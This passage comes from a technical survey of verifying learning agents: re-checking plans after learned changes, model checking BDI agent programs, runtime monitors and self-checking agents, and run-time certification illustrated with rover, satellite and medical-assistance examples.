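There are only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, yet Gordon doubts that most readers could tell by looking at the plans whether the properties hold. Model checking shows that both do. One step helps show why. Suppose F is COLLECTING, I is RECEIVING and L is TRANSMITTING. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, then F and I both move to DELIVERING and L moves to RECEIVING. On the next step I can only deliver and L can only receive, so I delivers the samples without breaking P1, and L gives the response that P2 requires.

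### Changes that never need a new check

An agent saves the most time by skipping the re-check when a change is already known to be safe. Gordon sorts learned changes by how they affect the plan's transitions and proves in advance which kinds are safe. An agent can delete a transition between two states, or narrow it so that fewer joint actions trigger it. It can also add a transition, or widen an existing one so that more joint actions trigger it.

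Deleting and narrowing preserve every property of the kind considered here, since they remove runs and add none. This includes response properties, because deleting a transition between a trigger and its response removes the runs that used it rather than cutting them off before the response.

The properties apply only to infinite runs, so a run that gets stuck can't violate them. Suppose L loses its receive action. In the original plans, F delivers within the first two steps of every run and P2 requires an L-receive to follow, so every infinite run contains one. Without that action, all three machines soon stop, and P1 and P2 both hold because there are no infinite runs to violate them. Gordon notes that the learner must make sure it hasn't produced a plan that allows nothing, and was still developing an efficient test for this. Even that test would miss a plan in which some runs get stuck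 and others continue.

Adding and widening carry no such guarantee. If a forbidden action triggers a new transition, the invariance property fails at once.

Many useful changes remove one thing from a plan and add another. For example, an agent can redirect a joint action so that it leads from a given state to a different next state. If the action now follows an existing transition, or leaves the agent in the same state, no new action or state becomes reachable, and every invariance property that held before still holds. Gordon considers staying in the same state especially useful, since it's a natural choice when moving on no longer makes sense.

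Response properties may no longer hold, because the redirected action can create an endless loop. In one of Gordon's examples, every $a$ must eventually be followed by a $d$. Originally, taking $a$ in state 2 moves the agent to state 3. After the agent learns to stay in state 2 instead, it can do $b$ and then repeat $a$ forever, so $d$ never occurs.

| Learned change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans |
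|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | safe | safe | safe |
| Redirect an action to an existing transition, or stay put | safe | re-check | re-check |
| Redirect an action to a new transition | re-check | re-check | re-check |
| Widen or add a transition | re-check | re-check | re-check |

The entries marked "safe" hold for plans of any size, so state explosion does not matter for these changes once the original plan has passed its check.

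### What goes wrong when agents learn separately

The last column of the table is stricter because a small change in one agent's plan can have a different effect on the team's plan. Suppose L changes its plan so that when it transmits while I is receiving, it stays in TRANSMITTING instead of moving to RECEIVING. From the same starting point as before, F delivers, I receives and L transmits. F and I move to DELIVERING, but L stays in TRANSMITTING. On the next step, I can only deliver and L may transmit, which P1 forbids.

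I's plan keeps it in DELIVERING as long as L transmits, and L's plan keeps it in TRANSMITTING as long as I delivers. The two can go on like this forever, in which case L never receives and P2 fails as well.

Neither rover changed its plan. L's plan had always let it transmit while I delivered, but the combined plans had ruled this out because L had left TRANSMITTING by the time I started to deliver. Nobody can see that by examining L's plan alone, so proving that L's change is harmless for L does little to show that it is harmless for the team.

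Widening can cause the same kind of problem. The joint plan has a transition between two joint states only if some joint action triggers the matching move in every agent's plan. If one agent widens its part, the plans may share such an action where they had none before, and the joint plan gains a transition.

Deleting and narrowing stay safe because removing options from one agent can only remove options from the team. An agent that makes only these changes can learn without anyone having to rebuild the joint plan. But each change leaves the agent with fewer options, which limits how much it can learn this way.

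### Re-checking only what the change can affect

For the other changes, Gordon tries to make the re-check as small as possible. Updating the joint plan is the easier part. Three agents with 25 states each and 12 joint actions have a joint table of 25³ × 12 = 187,500 entries. If one agent alters one entry in its own table, the change affects only the entries for the altered action in joint states that include the altered state, so 25² = 625 entries need updating. With 45 states per agent, 2,025 of 1,093,500 entries need updating.

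The search can also start from those joint states instead of from the beginning. The algorithm keeps the ones that the previous search reached, takes the altered action from each, and then continues like an ordinary search. Since the old plan passed its check, any new violation must involve the altered action or something after it. This argument works for invariance properties and for properties about later events, such as P2, but not for properties about earlier events, such as "every delivery comes after a collection".

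In the worst case, this restarted search takes as much computation as a full one, for the same reason that Sokolsky and Smolka found. When checking an invariance property, the algorithm can skip states it visited last time, but the altered transition may lead into a large part of the plan that was unreachable before. For response properties, it has to search again even through states it visited last time, because a state may be harmless on one path but part of a violation on another, where a trigger has not yet been followed by its response.

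Gordon found a much faster test for widening that works when there is a single plan to check, either one agent's or a joint plan the whole team shares. Widening a transition within one plan creates no new connection between states, because the added actions lead to a state that the old actions already led to. Checking the added actions is therefore enough.

Let $y$ be the set of joint actions that triggered the transition before, and $z$ the set of added ones. For an invariance property "never $p$", the test passes if no action in $z$ is a case of $p$, or if the plan never reaches the transition in the first place. This test is both sound and complete. For a response property "every $p$ is eventually followed by $q$", the test has two cases:

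- If every action in $y$ is a response, then every action in $z$ must also be a response, and none may be a trigger.
- If some action in $y$ is not a response, then it is enough that no action in $z$ is a trigger.

The second case is sound because any run of the widened plan becomes a run of the old plan if we replace each added action with an old action from $y$ that isn't a response. Every trigger in the old plan's run gets a response. The replacements aren't responses, so all of those responses are also in the widened plan's run. That run has no extra triggers, so each of its triggers gets a response too.

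The response test isn't complete, so it can reject changes that are fine. Suppose the rover team shares a joint plan and widens the step described earlier, in which F delivers, I receives and L transmits, so that L may also receive at that moment. The test rejects the added action because it contains an F-deliver, which is a trigger. But the action also contains the L-receive that P2 requires, and a response at the same moment counts, so the change doesn't violate P2. The test rejects any widening that gives F a new occasion to deliver, whatever L does afterward.

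### The experiment

Gordon timed these methods on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, using randomly generated plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states each and 12 joint actions. The tests covered five invariance and five response properties, with six runs per property, so every average for one kind of property comes from 30 runs. In each run, the agents shared a joint plan, a random change widened one transition, and every method checked the same new plan.

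| Property | Method | 25 states per agent | 45 states per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Full check | 0.024 s | 0.205 s |
| Invariance | Restarted search | 0.000002 s | 0.000003 s |
| Invariance | Specialised test | 0.000001 s | 0.000002 s |
| Response | Full check | 96.6 s | 2,871 s |
| Response | Restarted search | 94.7 s | 2,424 s |
| Response | Specialised test | 0.000007 s | 0.000006 s |

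Gordon's headline result, a speedup of about half a billion times, comes from the times in the last column for response properties. (The paper's column labelled "spd" gives the new time divided by the old one, so smaller numbers are better.) The full check took 48 minutes, while the specialised test took six millionths of a second, and its time did not increase as the plan grew. The restarted search was only about 16% faster than the full check at 45 states, and the difference was not statistically significant.

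The half-billion figure overstates the gain for an agent that only needs a yes or no, because the full check doesn't stop at the first error. At 45 states it found 12,553 errors per run on average, and it launches a further search for each one. Dividing 2,871 seconds by 12,553 gives about 0.23 seconds per error.

In another set of runs, Gordon made arbitrary changes to one of three separate plans. Several printed totals for these runs don't match the sum of their parts, but the separate times are still informative. None of the changes caused an error, and the full search for response violations at 45 states took only 0.18 seconds. Nearly all of the 48 minutes therefore seems to have been spent listing errors. A full check that stopped at the first error would probably have taken a few tenths of a second, which would still make the specialised test tens of thousands of times faster.

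The specialised test is fast, but it also rejects safe changes. Gordon reports that 33% of its predictions were false errors at 25 states and 50% at 45. At each size, it rejected 22 of 30 changes (73%). If the percentages refer to all 30 predictions, 15 of the 22 rejections at 45 states were mistaken, so the test rejected more safe changes than harmful ones at that size.

Gordon isn't much troubled by this, because an agent could try a long series of other changes in the time one full check takes. That works if many different changes would meet the agent's need, but not if it needs one particular change. A change that adds a trigger will fail however often the agent tries it. Gordon also suggests running the slower search whenever the quick test rejects a change. This would remove the false errors, but in these experiments the agent would have needed the slower search for about three in every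 four changes.

The random plans were also unusual because Gordon removed every trigger from them to make sure that each plan satisfied its response property at the start. The property "every trigger is eventually followed by a response" then held because no trigger could occur. Removing the triggers also allowed the full check to test only whether the first trigger in a run gets a response. For plans without triggers that have undergone a single change, this gives the same answer as testing every trigger. An agent in service would usually have a plan with many triggers, and the experiment provides little evidence about false-error rates or timings for such plans.

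Gordon built a working version of the rovers, with separate plans that evolved together. Gordon also built a system in which two agents play a board game while one improves its strategy. The paper reports significant speedups for the rovers but gives no figures.

### What the framework leaves out

Re-checking only the current plan avoids checking the enormous number of plans an agent might learn, but the number of joint states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with 25 states each have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint states. Visiting all of them at a million states per second would take about three years, and the agents might have to do it after every change. Only the results proved in advance and the specialised tests avoid this search, and when the agents have separate plans, those methods apply only to deleting and narrowing.

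The framework also assumes that an agent makes one change at a time and re-checks after each, but some improvements take several changes. Letting an agent take an extra action in some state, for instance, may mean altering several transitions, and the plan might fail a check partway through even though the finished version would pass. Gordon leaves open whether to check such changes one by one or all together. The method suits a learner that edits a table far better than it suits a neural network, where one training step can alter every weight.

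An agent also adopts its new plan in the middle of a run, when the agents may be in a joint state that the new plan never reaches from its own starting states. A full check from those starting states would then miss what happens next. Gordon touches on this in an example where rover I gets stuck at the lander and adopts a temporary plan of staying in DELIVERING, which then has to become a starting state of the new plan.

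The model includes almost nothing about the environment. The plans describe what the agents do, and the check covers all their choices, so its result holds whatever their sensors detect. But the check doesn't show whether the actions work. P2 guarantees that L will carry out its receive action, not that the samples will arrive, so L could satisfy P2 with I overturned in a crater. The properties have no deadlines, so P2 also holds if L receives a million steps later. The plans also have no probabilities, whereas later methods re-verify probabilistic models, which can at least express how likely an action is to fail.

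Gordon considered a simpler way to guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action, which is to block the action at run time. The objection was that nobody would know whether the plan still served the agent's goals without that action. This worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the deletions that the framework accepts without a check.

The proofs also take the list of possible actions as fixed. If an agent discovers a new action, or finds that a familiar one now has a different effect, the vocabulary in which its plan and properties are written changes. Twenty years after Gordon's paper, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) still treated part of this problem as a research programme. It concerns BDI agents, whose programs are organised around beliefs, desires and intentions, and outlines an initial design for agents that learn new descriptions of their actions and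 fit them into existing plans. The proposed work aimed to verify and eventually certify such agents.

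## Agent programs: from checking before release to monitoring at run time

Gordon's agents follow plans in the form of tables. Programmers more often write agents in special-purpose languages, most of which follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs about itself and its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). When something happens, the agent looks for a plan that fits the event and its current beliefs, then carries out that plan.

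### Model checkers for agent programs

AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, lets an agent accumulate beliefs, goals and messages without limit, but a model checker such as SPIN needs a finite model. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. The programmer sets the maximum number of beliefs, pending events, active plans and unread messages, and a translator turns the program into a model for SPIN. If an agent exceeds a limit during the search, the check stops with an error. A second translator produces Java code for Java PathFinder, a model checker that executes a Java program along every possible path. This approach needs few of these limits, but the programmer must ensure that the agent's data stays small.

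Both translators turn statements about the agent's beliefs and goals into statements about its data. For example, a robot believes there is garbage in front of it if that belief is in its stored list.

In the test scenario, robot 1 searches a 5 × 5 grid for garbage and carries each piece to robot 2, which burns it. The team expected that whenever robot 1 believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage where robot 2 stands. The model checkers found a counterexample. Robot 2 can burn the last piece while robot 1 is still next to it and hasn't updated its beliefs. Robot 1 then briefly believes there is garbage, although none is left and no more will arrive.

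For another property of these robots, SPIN searched 333,413 states in 66 seconds. Java PathFinder searched 236,946 states and took almost 19 hours, since it works through compiled Java instructions instead of an abstract model. With the two pieces of garbage in fixed places, SPIN took 5 seconds and Java PathFinder took 77 seconds, so Java PathFinder's check had taken nearly 900 times longer when the places were unknown.

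MCMAS, the model checker that Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended, takes a description of the agents and their environment in its own input language. Somebody has to rewrite the agent in that language, usually at least partly by hand, and Costantini points out that nothing guarantees the rewritten version behaves like the original.

The MCAPL framework avoids the rewriting by checking the program that will actually run. It combines a toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages in Java with AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder that Bordini, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains how AJPF handles several agents. At each step a scheduler lists the agents that could act next, and the checker tries each in turn, backtracking after each attempt and skipping states it has already visited.

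AJPF inherits Java PathFinder's slowness, which is one reason Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) added a way to export its models to SPIN and the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Researchers were still using MCAPL a decade later, for instance in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024).

All of these tools still require a description of the environment. Bordini and colleagues wrote that it was "still far from clear" whether their approach could cope with open systems or evolving agents.

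### Checking what the agent chooses, given what it believes

In "Verifying Autonomous Systems" (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster responded to the unknown environment by aiming to prove that a robot never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, rather than that it never hurts anyone. This requires only the robot's program and a list of the inputs it can receive, whereas proving that it never hurts anyone would require a model of everything people might do near it.

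Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, work this out in detail. In their notation, the property changes from

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \Box\,B_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\text{bad},$$

where $B_{\text{agent}}$ means "the agent believes that". They first read the agent's code to find out which perceptions and messages could affect it. During the search, the checker supplies these inputs in every possible combination, including combinations that make no physical sense. A property that passes therefore holds however the world behaves, as long as the world can affect the agent only through the listed inputs.

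Conclusions about the world depend on assumptions, which Dennis and colleagues state in the theorem instead of leaving them implicit in the model. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for an earthquake survivor. Model checking proves that the robot eventually believes either that it sees the survivor or that it has visited all nine squares. To conclude that the robot really finds the survivor, the researchers assume that its sensors are accurate and its motors work. They also assume that the survivor stays still, because the proof fails if the survivor can move.

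They also checked an agent that flies a satellite to the middle of a line formation and switches to a spare fuel line when a thruster breaks. The properties in the table differ slightly, but the growth comes mainly from the number of inputs.

| Satellite check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thruster can break | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

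The last check proved only that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or believes it has a broken thruster. Dennis and colleagues proved for one thruster that the satellite recovers if the repair works. Proving the same for all three thrusters required an automaton too large to build in reasonable time. The approach leaves out the physics, but with $n$ independent yes-or-no inputs there are still $2^n$ possible combinations each time the agent acts.

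The checks still revealed missing plans for cases where information changes quickly, such as a thruster breaking after the agent has aborted its manoeuvre. Simulation and tests on physical hardware had missed these cases.

Dennis and colleagues read the code of the other satellites to find out which messages a satellite might receive. They couldn't do this for agents whose code they didn't have, and they state that their results don't cover unknown agents or corrupted messages.

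### Costantini's argument, tested on Gordon's results

Costantini considers checks before release insufficient for agents that learn and for systems that strangers can join. Costantini argues that repeating the check after every round of learning doesn't solve the problem, because some properties remain difficult or impossible to check fully.

One of Costantini's examples is an agent that draws on a limited resource, such as water, which it or other agents replenish. The stock must never fall below a threshold. Supplies and withdrawals can occur in any order and amount, so the number of situations to check is unlimited. Checking before release would show only that the agent meets this requirement if supply is generous and consumption modest.

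The example is weaker than it looks, because the property can sometimes be proved before release. Suppose the program refuses any withdrawal that would take the stock below the threshold, and nothing else can lower the stock. If the stock starts above the threshold, no supply or permitted withdrawal can bring it below, so the property holds for every sequence of events. This short proof covers infinitely many situations. It can't show that the agent will get as much water as it needs, because that depends on the supply.

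Gordon's results also count against the argument in its general form. Some changes never need a new check, and re-checking after the others can be quick if the plans are small. The result of a check also holds whatever the sensors report. Repeated checks can therefore be enough for an agent that edits a finite plan and must satisfy properties about its own actions.

But Gordon's method needs the current plan of every agent. An unfamiliar agent may refuse to send its plan or send one it doesn't follow. The method also needs a fixed list of actions, so it can't check an agent that learns to recognise a new kind of event and forms goals around it. Costantini's argument is sound for these cases. Costantini leaves to future work the question of which properties need run-time checks.

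### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor has to judge an execution that isn't over. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart dealt with this in "Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL" (2011) by giving temporal logic three verdicts. If $u$ is the finite trace so far and $\varphi$ is the property, the verdict is

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

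A program builds the monitor from the property before the agent starts:

1. It translates $\varphi$ into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying $\varphi$, and $\neg\varphi$ into one that accepts exactly those violating it.
2. In each automaton it deletes the states from which no accepted trace can continue.
3. It combines the two automata into a single table. For each monitor state and each event, the table gives the next state. Each state has a verdict, which is "false" if the automaton for $\varphi$ has no states left, "true" if the one for $\neg\varphi$ has none left, and "undecided" if both can still continue.

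While the agent runs, the monitor reads each event, looks up the next state and outputs a verdict. A verdict of true or false is final because it holds for every possible continuation of the run.

For the rover property P1, which forbids rover I from delivering while the lander L transmits, the table has two states. The monitor starts in "undecided" and moves to "false" when it reads a joint action containing both I-deliver and L-transmit. It can never return "true", because the forbidden action could still occur at any later step.

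P2 requires every F-deliver to lead eventually to an L-receive. Whatever has happened so far, the trace could continue with L receiving at every step, which satisfies P2, or with F delivering and L never receiving again, which violates it. Both automata can therefore always continue, so the finished monitor is pointless to run because it has a single state with the verdict "undecided".

Under a widely used definition by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, a property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that would produce a verdict. P2 is not monitorable in this sense, but a version with a deadline is.

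| Property | Can the verdict be "true"? | Can it be "false"? |
|---|---|---|
| P1: I never delivers while L transmits | no | yes |
| L receives at least once | yes | no |
| L receives at some point and doesn't transmit before then | yes | yes |
| P2: L eventually receives after every F-deliver | no | no |
| L receives within five steps of every F-deliver | no | yes |

The deadline monitor only has to track how long the oldest unanswered delivery has been waiting, which takes seven states: one for no outstanding delivery, five for the stages of waiting and one for a violation. But the engineer has to choose the number of stages, and a deadline that is too short will produce violations that don't matter.

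Monitoring takes far less computation than an exhaustive search. A model checker would need about three years to search the joint states of the ten-agent team described earlier. The monitor for P1 stores one bit and does one table lookup per joint action, however many states the agents have. The table's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but formulas are usually short, and the program builds the table only once.

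Monitoring takes little computation because it checks a single trace. In the changed lander plan described earlier, L could stay in its transmitting state while I delivered, and could then either transmit or pause. A model checker finds the violation of P1 at once. If L chose to transmit only once in a thousand such occasions, a monitor would have about a 37% chance of seeing no violation in the first thousand ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), and the engineers would learn little from that result about the fault in the plan.

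A monitor can also detect a violation too late, as in the lock example. For properties about single actions, checking each action after the agent chooses it and before it takes effect solves this problem. A later section covers shields for learning agents, which develop this idea.

### Agents that check and repair themselves

Monitors usually run outside the system they watch. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2012) instead builds the checks into the agent, so that they can refer to its goals and plans as well as to outside events. Each state in the trace contains the agent's recorded history and the current version of its program. The program can change from one state to the next, but the constraints on it stay the same.

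The constraints use A-ILTL, a version of linear temporal logic with explicit time intervals. If $m$ and $n$ are points in time, then

- $F_{m,n}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some point between $m$ and $n$,
- $G_{m,n}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds throughout that interval,
- $N_{m,n}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ never holds in it.

An interval with an end solves the problem with P2, because an "eventually" that is still unmet when the interval ends becomes a violation. Costantini doesn't allow nested interval operators, which keeps the checks simple. Certain events can instead start a constraint, and other events can cancel it.

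One example is a mobile robot whose battery should stay above a minimum level for six hours after each recharge. Ordinary work such as cleaning or delivering packages doesn't affect this requirement, but exceptional work such as drying up a flood cancels it. The requirement also includes repairs for a low battery. The robot stops and alerts its user to a possible fault if the battery runs low after ordinary work, but heads for a recharging station if exceptional work drained it.

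The agent checks each constraint at a frequency that the designer sets, so it can miss a short violation between checks. Costantini suggests checking more often or adding a safety margin. Suppose a tank must hold at least 1,000 litres, consumers can draw up to 20 litres a minute and the agent checks every ten minutes. The level could fall 200 litres between checks, so the constraint should require at least 1,200 litres. This margin depends on the maximum rate of consumption, which is again an assumption about the environment.

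Some checks run before the agent acts. Costantini's "solve" and "solve_not" rules permit or block a proposed action according to the agent's current role and situation. For example, a car might be allowed to accelerate to a certain speed on a motorway but not in town.

A repair can cause harm even when the alarm that triggered it was correct. For example, a robot that sensibly stops in an empty corridor would create a danger by stopping in a doorway during an evacuation. A constraint determines when a repair runs, but proving that the repair is safe is a separate task. If the designer writes a short list of repairs in advance, a model checker can examine them before release like any other plans. This is much harder if the agent invents its own repairs.

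The constraint itself may also be wrong. Costantini quotes the view that writing specifications is the biggest obstacle to using run-time verification, and one of the published examples contains a specification error. It is meant to make an agent drop any goal that its designer didn't specify or its user didn't approve. The printed constraint requires the agent to *always* have such a goal, and the reaction to a violation is to drop the goal. Taken literally, this makes the agent drop goals that the designer specified and the user approved, and keep the others. Replacing "always" with "never" gives the intended rule.

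Costantini tested the approach in DALI, an agent language that extends the logic programming language Prolog. The agent managed a queue of requests that must never contain duplicates. One version used DALI's record of past actions, and the other used ordinary Prolog. The Prolog version was slightly faster with few requests, but the DALI version became faster as the number grew towards 500. Costantini concludes that the new constructs have acceptable overhead and even improve efficiency.

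The experiment doesn't measure the overhead of monitoring, though. Both versions check for duplicates, so there is no unchecked agent to compare them with, and neither uses periodic checks. The Prolog code shown in the paper also prints the entire queue after every successful operation, which the DALI code doesn't do, so some of the difference may come from printing.

Costantini's cost analysis is more informative. With $f$ constraints, one round of checks takes time

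$$O\big(f\,(t_{\text{fetch}} + t_{\text{applies}} + t_{\text{evaluate}} + t_{\text{verdict}})\big),$$

where the four terms are the longest times needed to fetch a constraint from memory, decide whether it applies now, evaluate its condition and decide whether events have violated or cancelled it. The number of states the agent could reach doesn't appear. However, two of the terms involve comparing event patterns with the agent's history, so they can grow if the agent never discards old events. Costantini accepts that the checks may slow an agent down and advises designers to use few constraints and choose the frequencies carefully.

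### Trace expressions and the assumptions behind a proof

Some rules about sequences of events can't be checked by a monitor with a fixed number of states. Suppose the lander must never receive more loads than rover F has delivered. The monitor has to count outstanding loads, and a finite table can't do that if the number has no limit. Linear temporal logic can't express the rule either.

Davide Ancona, Angelo Ferrando and Viviana Mascardi developed trace expressions, which can. With $d$ for a delivery and $r$ for a receipt, the rule is

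$$\tau = \epsilon \,\vee\, \big(d : ((r : \epsilon) \mid \tau)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ means that nothing more happens, the colon means "followed by", $\vee$ means "or", and the bar allows the events on its two sides to mix in any order. A trace may therefore end, or it may start with a delivery, after which one receipt is due at any later time and the whole pattern may start again.

The monitor rewrites the expression after each event. After seven deliveries and four receipts, for example, the expression contains three receipts still due. If a receipt occurs when none is due, the monitor cannot rewrite the expression and reports a violation. The system may finish only when no receipts are due. Costantini reports that, in most experimental cases, checking takes time proportional to the length of the trace. The memory needed for this rule grows with the number of receipts still due.

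A trace expression ranges over a fixed set of events, which the designer has to list. A monitor can't apply a rule to a kind of event that nobody described, so monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem of the open environment.

Trace expressions can also connect model checking to monitoring, as Ferrando, Dennis, Ancona, Fisher and Mascardi proposed in "Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification" (2018). The engineer writes the assumptions about the environment as a trace expression. One program turns it into the environment model that AJPF uses to check the agent before release, and another turns the same expression into a monitor. If the monitor later detects a sequence of events that the expression doesn't allow, the agent has left the conditions for which the proof holds.

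Such a warning can come before any harm, because an assumption can fail before the agent violates its property. The agent or its operator can then switch to a cautious mode or run the model checker again with weaker assumptions. The method also reduces the computation needed for the original check, since the checker can leave out combinations of inputs that the assumptions exclude.

Not every assumption can be monitored easily. The satellite proof assumed that whenever the agent switches a fuel line, it eventually believes that the thruster works again. This has the same form as P2, so no finite trace can refute it unless the engineer adds a deadline. The proof also assumed that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort its mission, and a monitor can detect a violation of that. The assumption that the rescue robot's sensors are accurate is harder to monitor, because a monitor that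 relies on the same sensors may have no independent evidence that they are wrong.

In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues apply a related idea to the agent's own actions. Each action has a description of its expected result, and the agent keeps a log of what its recent actions achieved. When too many recent attempts at an action fail, the agent learns a new description from the log and uses an automated planner to repair the affected plans.

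In their example, a robot patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3, until an obstacle blocks the way from 0 to 1. Its next two attempts at this move end at waypoint 3, and the two after that leave it at 0. The algorithm gives these four failures weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that recent ones count more. The description "ends at 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "nothing changes" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent adopts the second. The planner can then replace the blocked move with a detour from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 1.

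The robot had to fail several times before it learned anything. That may be acceptable on a patrol, but a drone may be destroyed the first time it fails. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, the earlier outline of this research, warns that a controlled stop may be safer where learning from failure is dangerous. It also proposes re-verifying repaired plans with AJPF, since a new plan could break a safety property that the old one satisfied. The satellite results suggest re-verification could take from seconds to more than an hour, depending on how many inputs the agent has.

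### Monitors that look ahead

An ordinary monitor considers every continuation of the trace, including physically impossible ones. A predictive monitor uses a model of the system to rule some of them out, which lets it reach a verdict earlier. Suppose L's receiver has failed permanently and the model includes this. No possible continuation then contains an L-receive, so the monitor can report a violation of P2 as soon as F delivers again. But somebody has to build the model and keep it up to date, and if the model is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too.

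In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes using large language models for part of this work. They could translate requirements from ordinary language into formal properties, fill gaps in incomplete traces and predict likely next events. In one example, when a pedestrian is near a crossing, a language model trained on driving logs predicts that the car will brake. The monitor uses this prediction to estimate the risk of a safety violation sooner than it could from observation alone. Monitors could also guard systems that contain language models, which a later section covers.

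Ferrando uses formal methods to construct monitors and enforce properties, because language models make mistakes and give no guarantees. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor discards it and returns to checking only what it has observed. Ferrando argues that this fallback prevents the language model's errors from compromising correctness.

That is true for verdicts on the observed trace, provided the system recognises the unreliable prediction in time. The paper sets out a research agenda without reporting experiments, and it doesn't provide a test for this. A confident but false prediction could make a car brake hard on a clear road and be hit from behind, and going back to the observed trace afterwards wouldn't undo the collision. Translated requirements also need checking, since a language model could easily confuse "always" and "never", as happens in Costantini's printed example.

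A query to a language model is also slower than a table lookup, which takes almost no time, and Ferrando notes that it may take too long for driving or medical robotics. The paper suggests using smaller models trained to imitate large ones, or making the predictions in advance. It leaves open which applications such monitors would be fast enough for.

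## Running the model checker again as the environment changes

A monitor checks what has happened so far. It can detect that an alarm failed to go out, but it can't calculate how likely the next one is to fail, or whether a different configuration would do better. Calculating these requires a model and a model checker. Researchers on self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself while running, have therefore tried to make model checking fast enough to repeat whenever conditions change.

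### Certification completed at run time

Certification is the judgement that a system poses no unacceptable risk when used in a particular setting. Regulators usually make this judgement before release, from evidence about the finished product. This doesn't suit a system that works out part of its behaviour after release. Rushby suggested in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) that such a system could use the same methods of analysis while it runs, completing its certification "just-in-time".

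A check run while the system is in service can also be smaller than one run before release, because it can start from the system's current state and explore only as far ahead as the next decision requires, instead of covering every state the system might reach.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, puts the safety argument in the form of a theorem:

$$A_1, \dots, A_n,\, S \vdash R.$$

Engineers prove before release that the requirements $R$ follow from the design $S$ and the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Monitors then check the assumptions in service, as Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues later did with trace expressions for BDI agents.

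Rushby wanted run-time checks to supplement the usual evidence. Existing methods work well enough that accidents seldom happen in conditions the designers foresaw, so run-time checks would help mostly in unforeseen ones.

Rushby gives the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and both had known faults. The one in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them, and the backup systems stayed off because the computers never reported that both had failed. A monitor for a property of the whole system, such as "the fuel pumps run at least once an hour", could have caught the problem. A monitor for the software's detailed requirements would have missed it because the requirements were wrong.

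Some assumptions cannot be monitored. In August 2005, the unit that supplies air and motion data on a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure relied on the assumption that at most one was faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. Monitoring that assumption would have required a reliable way to tell which accelerometers were faulty, and Rushby points out that fault tolerance would be easy if faulty components could always be identified reliably.

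### Specification, environment and requirements

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-adaptive software needs quantitative verification at runtime*, start from almost the same condition:

$$S, D \models R.$$

$S$ specifies what the software does, $D$ describes the environment, and $R$ states what people want to be true in the world. The condition can stop being useful if the program does not implement $S$, the environment departs from $D$, or $R$ does not capture what users need. Calinescu and colleagues deal with changes in $D$.

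Their $D$ contains numbers, such as how often an outside service fails. When an assumption breaks, Rushby's monitor can raise an alert, but a system with a numerical $D$ can insert the new value and check whether $R$ still holds. If it doesn't, the system can look for another specification $S'$ that satisfies $R$ in the new environment.

They organise this as a loop with four stages, which software engineers know as MAPE:

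- Monitoring collects data and updates $D$.
- Analysis checks $R$ against the updated model.
- Planning looks for a configuration that meets $R$, if the current one doesn't.
- Execution switches the system to that configuration.

### The medical-assistance example

In one example, an application cares for patients remotely, using outside services to send alarms, analyse a patient's data and change the patient's drugs. The alarm service fails in a fraction $x = 0.04$ of calls and the analysis service in a fraction $y = 0.0015$.

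The model is a Markov chain, a transition system in which every transition has a probability and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. After a successful analysis, the system sends an alarm with probability 0.12. Otherwise it changes the drugs or does nothing. One requirement limits the probability that an alarm fails after an analysis:

$$\text{analysis} \Rightarrow P_{\le 0.005}\,[\,\neg\,\text{request}\;\,U\;\,\text{failed-alarm}\,].$$

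The $U$ stands for "until", so the formula covers an alarm that fails before the next request arrives. Other requirements limit the probability of any service failure over the system's lifetime to 0.14 and the expected cost of handling a request to 10.

For an alarm to fail after an analysis, the analysis must succeed, its result must call for an alarm, and the alarm service must fail. The probability is

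$$P_1 = (1-y) \times 0.12 \times x = 0.9985 \times 0.12 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0048,$$

which is just under the limit. It exceeds 0.005 once $x$ passes about 0.0417.

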